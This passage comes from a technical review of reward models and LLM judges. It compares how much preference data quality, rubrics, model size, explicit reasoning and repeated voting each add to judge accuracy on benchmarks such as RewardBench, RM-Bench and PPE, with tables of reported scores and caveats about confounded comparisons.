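An 8B Llama model trained on the V2 data beats the earlier 70B leader by 12 points, while Qwen3-8B trained on the same data beats it by 5.5. Both leads are substantial, but it is uncertain how far the Llama result generalises, and a team using another base model may see a smaller gain.

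### Three thousand examples with rubrics

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so it carries at most one bit of information. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) supply much more information per example and need far fewer examples.

Their system uses two models, both built on Qwen3-8B. The first reads a prompt with two responses and writes a rubric for that comparison. The second judges the responses by the rubric. To create training rubrics, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model analysed each response on the relevant dimensions, quoting supporting passages, and then condensed the differences into a few rules. The team kept a rubric only if a language model following it chose the response labelled as better.

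For the seven-word prompt about a company's website, one response is a complete paragraph, while the other is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B preferred the report, citing its detail. The rubric writer's first rule was that the summary must not be cut off, and with that rule the judge chose the paragraph.

Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the judge, which had no training as a judge, averaged 76.4% without rubrics and 85.8% with them. Rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step, without the detailed comparison first, gave only 79.0%. Fine-tuning the judge on 3,000 examples raised the average to 87.0%, with no clear further benefit from using up to 20,000. The rubric writer also needed little data, as the average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000.

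The early plateau makes sense, because the rubric writer has already seen both responses. Once a rule forbids breaking off mid-sentence, for example, the judge has little left to decide. Writing the rubric takes most of the skill, and the 8B model learned to do that from a teacher almost 30 times its size. The method needs fewer labelled examples, but each one takes more work to produce, so it doesn't show that 3,000 ordinary preference pairs would be enough.

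The benefit of rubrics may also be smaller than it looks. The CDRRM team measured Qwen3-8B without rubrics at 74.7% on RM-Bench, but Xu and colleagues measured the same model at 79.9%. With the higher figure as the baseline, the gain from rubrics on that test shrinks from 11.4 points to 6.2.

### Two and a half million samples without reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce instead trained their FARE judges on 2.5 million samples. Only a third are pairwise comparisons. In the others, the judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution, check an answer with or without a reference answer, or give a rating. About 1.4 million samples came from existing datasets. The team made the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls, or by having 12 language models answer questions with known solutions and sorting the answers into right and wrong.

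The team avoided online reinforcement learning because it is expensive and unstable at this scale. Instead, the judge generates four judgements for each sample in a large batch. The team randomly keeps one correct judgement per sample, drops samples that have none, and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. The updated judge is then used for the next batch.

The fairest comparison is between the FARE models and the models they started from. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. FARE-8B started from the base version of Qwen3-8B after a short round of preliminary fine-tuning. The table also includes the ordinary Qwen3-8B chat model.

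| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, preliminary | 48.3% | 60.5% | 78.1% | 59.7% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 52.3% | 64.8% | 79.9% | 64.8% | 56.7 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4% | 71.7% | 89.9% | 61.3% | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.5% | 76.7% | 84.4 |

(When2Call tests whether a judge knows when a model should use a tool. ProcessBench tests whether it can locate the first error in a mathematical solution, and its scores are F1 values.)

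For a dataset this large, the gains on ordinary pairwise tests are modest. FARE-20B improves on gpt-oss-20B by 0.6 points on RM-Bench and 2.7 on the correctness half of PPE, and FARE-8B is slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-8B on both. The gain on JudgeBench is larger, but in this table a judge gets credit on that test only if it is right whichever response comes first. Averaged over five tests, FARE-20B gives the same verdict in both orders on 82.9% of pairs, compared with 77.8% for gpt-oss-20B. So some of the JudgeBench gain probably comes from greater consistency rather than better detection of errors.

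The large gains are on tool use and on finding wrong steps. The tool-use result should count for less, because the training data included preference pairs that When2Call released alongside its test.

The selection method may explain why the judge improved more at locating errors than at choosing between responses. Like STaR, it can let lucky guesses into the training data. A judge that guesses which of two responses is better has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. If it guesses which of ten steps contains the error, the chance is 34%, so a correct judgement is better evidence of sound reasoning.

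Much of the lead that Xu and colleagues emphasise, FARE-20B's over specialised judges with 70 billion parameters, came from its base model, gpt-oss-20B. Before they trained it, gpt-oss-20B scored 89.9% on RM-Bench, against 82.7% for J1-70B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. They didn't test reinforcement learning on the same 2.5 million samples, so their results don't show which training method is better.

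A smaller experiment in the paper shows how much it helps to match the data to the task. On a benchmark where judges compare test cases for code, training on the full 2.5 million samples improved gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points. One further round of training on 15,000 pairs about code added another 10.5 points.

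## Which gives the larger gain when one study varies both?

Which gives the larger gain depends on which part of the training pipeline changes. Replacing the preference data with a much better set added more accuracy than increasing the model from 8 to 70 billion parameters. When judges were trained on the same labels, teaching them to reason instead of giving only a verdict added about as much accuracy as doubling the model's size, and often less.

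### Gain per doubling

Different studies use different model sizes, so comparing them takes a common unit. If a model with $N_1$ parameters scores $S_1$ and a larger one with $N_2$ parameters scores $S_2$, the gain per doubling is

$$g = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

The denominator is the number of times the smaller model's size must double to equal the larger model's. Going from 7B to 14B is one doubling, and 7B to 32B is 2.19.

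The RM-R1 judges that Chen and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-Instruct average 73.9% at 7B, 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B. The total gain is 7.3 points over 2.19 doublings in model size, or 3.3 points per doubling. The first doubling added 3.9 points, and the increase from 14B to 32B added 2.9 points per doubling.

At 32B, the full pipeline beats fine-tuning on verdicts alone by 3.8 points (81.2% against 77.4%). At 3.3 points per doubling of judge size, learning to reason was worth about 1.1 doublings. Similarly, the 14B judge with the full pipeline (77.8%) does about as well as the 32B judge trained only on verdicts.

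That equivalence is an average over three tests that disagree:

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B | Gain per doubling | Gain from reasoning at 32B | The same in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| RM-Bench | 70.2% | 76.1% | 79.1% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| RMB | 66.4% | 69.2% | 73.0% | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Average | 73.9% | 77.8% | 81.2% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

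The pipeline's gain also depends on the baseline. Compared with the untrained 32B model, which scores 85.8% on RewardBench, the pipeline adds 5.6 points, the same gain as two doublings of model size. The trained 7B judge scores 85.2%, so training made up for nearly all of a more than fourfold difference in size.

A larger judge helps far more in some subjects than in others. On RM-Bench, the gain per doubling of size is 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.6 in code and 4.0 in chat, but only 0.6 in safety, where the 7B judge already scores 92.6%. Chen and colleagues gave each size its own learning rate, so the trend is less likely to come from a learning rate that happened to suit the largest model.

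### Four model families on the same data

In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues trained scalar reward models of many sizes on the same 26 million curated pairs. These are the averages over seven tests:

| Family | Score at each size | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B 70.9%, 1.7B 75.2%, 4B 77.8%, 8B 79.3% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 | 1B 72.3%, 3B 77.1%, 8B 85.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B 74.0%, 9B 82.8% | 4.1 |
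| Gemma 3 | 1B 76.3%, 4B 77.1% | 0.4 |

Every family improves with size, but the rates differ by a factor of more than ten. For Qwen3, the gain per doubling falls from 2.9 points between the two smallest models to 1.5 between the two largest, while for Llama it rises from 3.0 to 6.1. The two smaller Llama models are from a later release (3.2) than the 8B model (3.1), so they differ in more than size.

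The Gemma 3 pair may not be a fair comparison either. The 1B model's name has the suffix for instruction tuning, but the 4B model's name doesn't. If the 4B backbone had no instruction tuning, that could hide most of the benefit of size, since the Allen Institute's reward models scored almost 8 points lower when their Llama backbone lacked it.

Model family can matter more than a large difference in size. The 1B Gemma 3 model scores 76.3%, slightly higher than the 75.4% of a Qwen2.5 model with seven times as many parameters, although both were trained on the same pairs.

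Within the Qwen3 family, scores improved most on RewardBench 2, from 61.3% at 0.6B to 78.2% at 8B. Much of that gain came from Ties (34.0% to 72.9%) and Factuality (58.2% to 79.8%), where the Allen Institute's larger models also gained. Scores on the other six tests rose by 5 to 9 points. The RM-Bench results again suggest that larger models are less prone to style bias. Accuracy barely changed on easy comparisons (90.3% to 91.9%) but rose from 54.8% to 70.1% on hard ones.

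JudgeBench is an exception to the upward trend, with the 1.7B model scoring 72.9% and the 4B model 69.5%. The difference is about 12 pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance.

### New data against nine times the parameters

Skywork's new data raised the average score of its Llama 3.1 8B reward model by 16.7 points. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B allows a comparison with the effect of size, because it comes from the same generation of Llama and Liu and colleagues say its developers reused Skywork's earlier data. The comparison is imperfect because a different team built the 70B model and also modified the loss function.

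| Test | 8B, old data | 70B, similar data | 8B, new data | Gain from size | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8% | 76.5% | 84.1% | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| PPE, votes | 62.2% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5% | 64.4% | 83.4% | 1.9 | 20.9 |
| RMB | 66.6% | 70.5% | 86.4% | 3.9 | 19.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7% | 75.4% | 92.8% | 10.7 | 28.1 |
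| JudgeBench | 62.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Average | 69.1% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 4.7 | 16.7 |

The new data helped more than the larger model on every test, and about three and a half times as much on average. The 70B model's gain was 1.5 points per doubling of model size, close to what *WorldPM* found for scalar reward models with a fixed recipe.

Both gains are a point smaller when measured from the first version of the old 8B model, which averaged 70.1%. The new data may also help other backbones less. A Gemma 2 2B model trained on Skywork's data scored 74.0%, compared with 65.8% for another team's reward model on the same backbone. For Qwen 7B models, the scores were 75.4% and 67.2%, though the other team used the older Qwen2. These gains of about 8 points are half of what Llama 8B gained from the new data, but still more than the 70B model gained from its size.

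It is tempting to express the 16.7 points as an equivalent increase in size, but the answer depends almost entirely on the gain per doubling that one assumes:

| Where the rate comes from | Points per doubling | Doublings needed | Equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B to 8B, new data | 6.1 | 2.7 | 53 billion |
| Llama, 1B to 8B, new data | 4.5 | 3.7 | 105 billion |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B, new data | 2.2 | 7.4 | 1.4 trillion |
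| Llama, 8B to 70B, old data | 1.5 | 11.1 | 18 trillion |

The last row has the most relevant rate, because the question is how large a model trained on the old data would have to be to match the 8B model trained on the new data. But 18 trillion parameters is about 250 times the size of the largest model behind the estimate, and the trend may not continue that far. Accuracy also can't keep rising by a fixed amount with each doubling in size, because it can't exceed 100%, or a lower limit where the labels are noisy. The safer conclusion is that no earlier open reward model in the comparison, at any size up to 70B, came within 10 points of the 8B model with the new data.

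### Reasoning and size in a two-by-two comparison

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) provides the most direct comparison for reasoning, with judges of two sizes, each with and without reasoning. All of them start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The reasoning judges (RRMs) were trained with the same GRPO reward as RM-R1 and had no judging traces to imitate. The controls (DirectJudge) use the same backbones and training data but give their verdicts without reasoning.

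| Test | 7B direct | 7B reasoning | 32B direct | 32B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| RewardBench: Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| RewardBench: overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| PandaLM | 70.3% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 78.8% |

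On RewardBench overall, reasoning added 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B, while the larger model added 9 to 10 points. On PandaLM, which uses human labels, reasoning added 2.6 and 2.1 points, and the larger model added about 6. Moving from 7B to 32B is more than two doublings, but the average gain per doubling was still larger than the gain from reasoning, at over 4 points on RewardBench and almost 3 on PandaLM.

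Reasoning gives a large benefit in one section that the overall score doesn't show. On questions about mathematics and code, the 7B judge that reasons scores 90.0%, nearly the same as the 32B judge that doesn't (90.9%). On Chat Hard, reasoning added less than a point at 7B and lowered the score by 4 points at 32B, while the larger size added 15 points for judges that don't reason. Reasoning could therefore replace a much larger model for grading mathematics, but it would be a poor substitute for subtle chat questions.

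The size gains here are probably too high, for two reasons. DeepSeek made its 7B model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics and its 32B model from the general version, so the 7B model had a disadvantage on chat that has little to do with its size. The 32B judges also trained on a broader mixture, with one sample in eight drawn from additional synthetic data, mostly questions with checkable answers.

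Chen and colleagues used the same DeepSeek backbones for a second set of RM-R1 judges, and their results fit the first explanation. These judges average 69.2% at 7B, 79.6% at 14B and 81.5% at 32B. Going from 7B to 14B added 10.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct backbones, while going from 14B to 32B added only 1.6 points per doubling. The 7B judge is especially weak on RMB, scoring 55.1% compared with 68.5% for the 14B judge. DeepSeek's 14B model also comes from the general version of Qwen2.5, so the backbone changes between 7B and 14B, where the large jump occurs.

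The two projects otherwise report similar results on RewardBench. RM-R1's versions with these backbones score 80.1% at 7B and 90.9% at 32B, compared with 82.2% and 91.2% for the RRMs. The RRM team collected about 420,000 preference pairs and the RM-R1 team about 72,000, but the differences in dataset size and content had little effect on these scores.

Much of the larger judge's advantage again seems to come from knowledge. On PPE's pairs of right and wrong answers, the 32B RRM scored 14.0 points higher than the 7B on general knowledge and 9.5 points higher on graduate-level science, but 6.3 points higher on mathematics, where the 7B already scored 88.0%.

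Training length is also part of the pipeline and could change the comparison. *Reward Reasoning Model* tracks the 7B judge on RewardBench during training and reports steady improvement in every section, with no sign of overfitting even late in the run. The 7B judge might therefore have improved further with more training. The curve covers only the 7B judge, so it is unclear whether longer training would narrow the gap with the 32B judge or help both equally. A 14B version falls between the other two, which also fits a steady benefit from size.

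### J1 at 8B and 70B

The J1 judges are Llama models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists their scores on three PPE tests (general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science) alongside those of Llama 3.1 chat models of the same sizes without that training. Each J1 verdict is the majority of 32 attempts.

| Judge | 8B | 70B | Gain from size |
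|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 56.9% | 68.8% | 11.9 |
| J1, 32 votes | 66.7% | 78.2% | 11.5 |
| Gain from training and voting | 9.8 | 9.4 | |

Among the untrained models, each doubling in size adds 3.8 points. The 8B model gained 9.8 points from training, equivalent to about 2.6 doublings, which puts it 2 points below an untrained model almost nine times larger.

Voting accounts for part of that gain. Liu and colleagues report that, across all of PPE's correctness tests, using 32 votes raised J1's score from 59.2% to 61.9% at 8B and from 72.9% to 73.7% at 70B. If voting helped as much on the three tests in the table, training alone added about 7 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, roughly the gain from doubling the judge's size twice.

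That is much more than the RRMs gained from reasoning, mainly because DirectJudge had already learned from preference labels and the untrained Llama models had not.

In J1, a larger judge also helps most where answers can be checked. Without voting, the 70B judge beats the 8B judge by 13.7 points on the correctness half of PPE, 6.0 on PPE's Arena votes, 7.6 on RewardBench and 9.3 on RM-Bench.

### Do larger models gain more from training?

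Size and training may not simply add up. If $T$ is a score with a given kind of training and $U$ the score without it, the interaction between training and size is

$$I = (T_{\text{large}} - U_{\text{large}}) - (T_{\text{small}} - U_{\text{small}})$$

A positive value means that training helps the larger model more, and a negative value means that it helps the smaller one more.

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1's average score before and after training at 7B, 14B and 32B, and found that the percentage improvement rose with size. They fitted a straight line to the three results, extended it to 3B and 72B, and concluded that the results "strongly support a scaling law".

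Using percentages doesn't exaggerate the effect, because the larger models presumably started from higher scores, so a larger percentage gain would also be a larger gain in points. But three sizes are very few for a scaling law. If training helped all three equally and the differences were only noise, the gains would still increase with model size one time in six. Any two data points fit a line, which leaves only one to test whether the trend is linear.

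Other studies don't show the same pattern. For the RRMs, adding reasoning gives an interaction of −1.2 points on RewardBench and −0.5 on PandaLM. The first figure has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, judging by the number of test pairs, so neither result is clearly different from zero. J1's interaction is −0.4 with voting and perhaps +1.5 without it. In *WorldPM*, extra training on forum votes helped the 7B models more than the 72B ones.

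There is better support for a positive interaction in a comparison with scalar reward models. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade team trained scalar models from the same Qwen2.5-Instruct backbones as RM-R1:

| RewardBench score | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's scalar models | 92.0% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| RM-R1 | 85.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Scalar lead | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The scalar models' lead over the reasoning judges shrinks steadily as the models get larger. The scalar models had less room to improve, but their lead also shrinks in relative terms. RM-R1 makes 1.8 times as many errors as the scalar model at 7B and 1.3 times as many at 32B. The two teams used different data, which could explain the scalar models' lead at any one size but doesn't as easily explain why it shrinks.

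RM-R1's small 7B judge also does poorly on a broader set of tests. It averages 73.9% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while Skywork's first 8B scalar model averages 77.5%. The two are level on RM-Bench, but the scalar model leads by 7.3 points on RewardBench and 2.9 on RMB. The scalar model also needs far less computation.

Chen and colleagues suggest a reason small models would benefit less. During reinforcement learning, weaker models often fail to produce good rubrics or convincing arguments on chat questions, so there is little good reasoning to reward. The team added distillation partly to solve this problem, but it evidently didn't fully work at 7B.

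This mechanism could also explain why the RRM results differ. The RRM backbones had already learned to reason at length from R1's output, so even the 7B model could produce useful reasoning for the reward to select. If so, the interaction depends on what the backbone can already do, and a small model with enough prior training in reasoning may gain as much as a large one. A study could test this by training Qwen2.5-Instruct and DeepSeek's versions on identical data at several sizes, each with a direct-verdict control.

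### Small models that beat a 70B model

Liu and colleagues report that their 1.7B reward model averages 75.2% across seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier 70B model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The smaller model wins on five of the tests but loses on RewardBench (90.3% against 95.1%) and RewardBench 2 (68.3% against 76.5%).

Most of the 1.7B model's deficit on RewardBench 2 comes from Ties, where it scores 48.7% and the 70B model scores 86.2%. Without that domain, the gap would be 2.3 points instead of 8.2. The smaller model also trails by more than 8 points in Factuality and 7 in Safety, but is slightly ahead in Math and Precise Instruction Following.

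The comparison shows that a small model with good data can beat a large one with worse data, but not that size has stopped mattering, because almost everything else differs too. The 1.7B model has a Qwen3 backbone, released in April 2025, nine months after Llama 3.1, and was trained on a dataset that didn't exist when the 70B model was trained. A 70B model trained on the new data would probably do better than either. Liu and colleagues didn't train one because of the cost, and they cite the Allen Institute's finding that larger backbones bring larger gains.

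Their results include a fairer comparison, because both reward models are scalar and built on Gemma 2. The 9B model, trained on the new data, averages 82.8%, while their earlier 27B model averages 71.2%. The 9B model scores higher on all seven tests, so here the data clearly outweighed a threefold difference in size.

Chen and colleagues make a similar claim for their 14B judge with the DeepSeek backbone. It averages 79.6%, ahead of INF-ORM-70B (78.8%) and Nvidia's 340B reward model (77.1%). Its lead over INF-ORM comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it is 10.6 points ahead. It trails by 6.2 points on RewardBench and 2.0 on RMB. They also say their 14B judge with the ordinary Qwen backbone "consistently surpasses" the Self-taught Evaluator, a 70B reasoning judge, but the larger judge scores 2 points higher on RewardBench.

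They claim in their abstract a lead of "up to 4.9%" over larger models. This matches the relative difference between the scores of their best judge and GPT-4o (81.5 is 4.9% more than 77.7). The lead is 3.8 percentage points, the unit used for every other gain here.

A lead this small can also depend on whose measurements one uses. Chen and colleagues report a score of 70.9% for INF-ORM-70B on RM-Bench, while Liu and colleagues report 75.4% in their main results and 73.8% in a later comparison. Using 75.4% would raise INF-ORM's average on the three tests to 80.3%, above the 14B judge's.

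That reversal would probably be a mistake. RM-Bench has 529 prompts in mathematics and only 129 in chat, but Chen and colleagues gave its four subjects equal weight. If every prompt counts equally, INF-ORM scores 73.9% on their figures, almost exactly the lower Skywork score. But the 14B judge, which is very strong in mathematics, would rise from 81.5% to 86.3%, and its overall lead would grow from 0.8 points to 1.4. Different weighting doesn't explain the 75.4%, so the two teams may also have run the model differently.

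Claims that larger models do worse need the same care. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, InternLM2's 7B reward model beat the 20B one by only a fraction of a point. Liu and colleagues tested both models, along with a 1.8B version, on a wider range of tests. Excluding RM-Bench, whose scores are uncertain, average accuracy on their other six tests rises with size, from 57.5% at 1.8B to 64.9% at 7B and 66.3% at 20B.

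Scores for general chat models can differ even more between papers. Chen and colleagues report 61.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RM-Bench, while Liu and colleagues report 74.5%. Neither team trained the model, so the 13.5-point difference must come from the prompt, the model version or the scoring method.

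## Can longer reasoning or repeated votes replace a larger judge?

Developers can also make a judge more accurate without changing its size or weights by using more computation for each verdict, either letting it reason longer or sampling several verdicts on the same pair and combining them. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy about as much as doubling the judge's size, mainly on mathematics and code. Combining verdicts usually adds only one to three points, apart from its effect on ties, and helps little when the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize the right answer.

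### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a judge is right with probability $p$ each time it judges a pair, and its errors are independent. The majority of $k$ votes, with $k$ odd, is right with probability

$$A_k = \sum_{m>k/2} \binom{k}{m} p^m (1-p)^{k-m}$$

If $p$ is 70%, all three votes are right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With enough votes, the majority would almost never be wrong.

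Repeated votes come from the same model reading the same text, so they tend to share errors. Suppose the judge is always right on 50% of pairs, always wrong on 20%, and right two-thirds of the time on the other 30%. A single vote is right 70% of the time (50% + ⅔ × 30%), but more votes can improve accuracy only on the last group.

| Votes | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
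| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a judge picks the better response in a pair only 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 35% of the time. With enough votes, the majority almost always matches the verdict the judge gives most often, so voting removes random errors but makes systematic ones happen nearly every time. A scalar reward model gains nothing from voting because it returns the same number every time.

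### Longer reasoning

Chen and colleagues, the RM-R1 team, trained a 14B judge with output limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, keeping the data and GRPO settings the same. They started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose clearly with the limit.

However, each judge had the same token limit in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the same trained judge reasons for longer. This backbone tends to produce long outputs, and a judgement that runs out of tokens before its verdict counts as wrong. A judge trained with a 512-token limit may therefore have spent much of its training learning to reach a verdict within the limit. Testing the 8,192-token judge at each shorter limit would separate the effect of the training limit from that of the testing limit.

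*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, so the weights are the same in both conditions. None of the models was trained as a judge. Each model judged every RewardBench pair in both orders, and the team measured computation in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). They also tried "n-best" aggregation, which uses three times as much computation as a single answer and so presumably combines three verdicts. The table gives unweighted averages over the benchmark's four sections.

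| Judge | Without thinking | n-best | With thinking | Computation for thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.0% | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 1.8 times |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size and used roughly twice the computation. In the earlier two-by-two comparison, reasoning added only 2 points at 7B on the same benchmark, but the control had already learned from preference labels.

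The 1.7B judge with thinking scores within about a point of the 4B judge without it (77.9% and 79.1%). If computation per token is proportional to size, the smaller judge also uses slightly less compute, since 1.8 × 1.7 is about 3.1, compared with 4. But it leads by almost 10 points in Reasoning (86.9% against 77.1%), ties in Chat Hard, and trails by 12.5 points in Safety.

Even with thinking, the smallest model scored 46.6% in Chat Hard and 48.1% in Safety, no better than guessing. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of capability before reasoning makes it reliable.

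Reasoning seems to reduce a judge's preference for longer responses, a weakness that is also smaller in larger reward models. When another model padded the rejected responses, the 4B judge's consistency was 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it.

A written rubric worked better than thinking for Safety. The rubric raised the 4B judge's score from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it to 87.7%, and the rubric needed about a quarter more computation than the plain prompt. A safety policy is largely a list of rules, so a judge that is given the list has less to infer. Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across sizes, but their 0.6B judge scored lower with the rubric (44.0%) than without it (47.8%).

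Very long reasoning doesn't always justify the extra tokens either. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench items. R1 scored 95.6% in the Reasoning section but only about 73% in both Safety and Chat Hard, for an average of 84.9%. The paper's own 27B judge, which writes far less but was trained to grade, averaged 86.0% on the full test. With only 300 items for R1, the two averages are too close to show which judge is better, but R1's extra tokens evidently gave it no advantage outside mathematics and code.

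### Three votes that act like one

The n-best results for the Qwen3 judges suggest that a judge's repeated votes are often wrong on the same pairs. Three votes raised the 4B judge's average from 79.1% to 80.0%, a gain of 0.9 points. If the votes had been independent, and equally accurate on every pair within a section, the average would have risen by about 7 points, to about 86%.

This is probably partly because a model that doesn't reason first tends to give the same answer each time. If it gives "A" a probability of 95%, three samples will all be A about 86% of the time, whether or not A is right. The answers of a judge that writes different reasons each time should vary more, so voting has more chance to change the result.

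### How DeepSeek-GRM votes

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek designed a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to produce that kind of variety. It reads a prompt with all its responses, writes principles for judging them, criticises each response under those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. A second sample can use different principles and so give different scores. The order of the responses is random each time, which also counters position bias.

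The final score of response $i$ is the sum over $k$ judgements:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose three judgements score responses A and B 7–7, 8–6 and 6–7. One favours each response and one is a tie, so a majority vote can't decide. Summing the scores gives A 21 and B 20, so A wins. Summing uses the size of each preference as well as its direction, and it makes ties rarer because the totals have a wider range than the individual scores.

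Some judgements rest on poor principles, so the team trained a second model to filter them. This "meta RM", a scalar model also built on Gemma-2-27B, estimates whether a judgement's verdict is correct. By default, only the better-rated half of the judgements counts towards the sum.

| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 85.2% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
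| One greedy judgement | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Sum of 32 | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Best 16 of 32 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Best 1 of 32 | 88.5% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 71.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes gain 3.1 points over a single random sample. But a single judgement can also come from greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. This avoids much of the randomness without extra computation, and 32 votes add only 1.1 points over it. Most of the benefit comes from the first eight votes, which already average 70.6%.

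The principles mainly help by improving each judgement, and they don't seem to make voting much more effective. Without them, eight votes raise the judge's average from 67.5% with greedy decoding to 68.0%, a gain of 0.5 points. With them, the gain is 0.7 points.

Voting helped least on the correctness half of PPE, where 32 votes added 0.6 points to the greedy result. The judge's errors there mostly come from missing knowledge or limited reasoning ability. When the team put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy on these questions rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Extra votes can't supply missing facts, but a larger model has more facts to begin with.

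The meta RM filter helps more than the votes do, but it is itself a second reward model. Keeping only the judgement it rates highest scores 65.2% on PPE correctness, better than any of the summed votes, but also 65.2% on RMB, worse than greedy decoding. An ordinary scalar model the team trained on the same backbone is also relatively strong on PPE correctness (66.7%) and weak on RMB (57.9%). The meta RM therefore probably adds its own judgement of the responses, with a scalar model's strengths and weaknesses, as well as detecting bad critiques.

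### 27 billion parameters against 671 billion

The team also trained larger judges from DeepSeek's own models and compared them on RewardBench. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, scored 88.4% with one greedy judgement. The 27B judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes and 89.8% with eight filtered votes. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding computation at grading time can improve results more than using a larger model.

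However, the judges above 27B had less training. Because of limited resources, they skipped reinforcement learning and were only fine-tuned on 50,000 filtered judgements. Before its own reinforcement learning, the 27B judge scored 84.5% with a greedy judgement and 85.3% with eight votes. That is 3 points below the 671B model, although the 27B judge had more fine-tuning data. The reported tie therefore reflects both voting and reinforcement learning, and a 671B judge with the full pipeline would probably have stayed ahead.

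Voting didn't save computation either. The 671B model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 37 billion of its parameters. Writing 32 judgements with a 27B model therefore takes about 23 times as much computation as writing one of the same length with the larger model (32 × 27 / 37). The smaller judge does need far less memory, which matters to anyone who can't host a 671B model, and it can write the 32 judgements in parallel.

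### Eight scores from GPT-5.4

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* by Lail and Markham (2026) reports a much larger gain from repeated grading. They tested general chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties. The judge saw each of the four responses separately, wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 10. "Ensembling" repeated this eight times and averaged the scores. The other main technique added one sentence of criteria for the domain, such as a reminder to check the reasoning steps in mathematics.

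| GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with criteria | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, with criteria | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Ensembling added 9.8 points at five times the cost, and criteria added 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. Lail and Markham fixed their criteria before collecting any data, so they couldn't have tuned them to the results. However, the criteria use the benchmark's domain labels, which tell the judge what each item is testing. When the judge gave a single score, most of the gain from the criteria came from Math (up 12.0 points) and Safety (up 3.3). Focus rose by 2.2 points and Factuality by 1.5, which could be chance, and Precise Instruction Following fell slightly.

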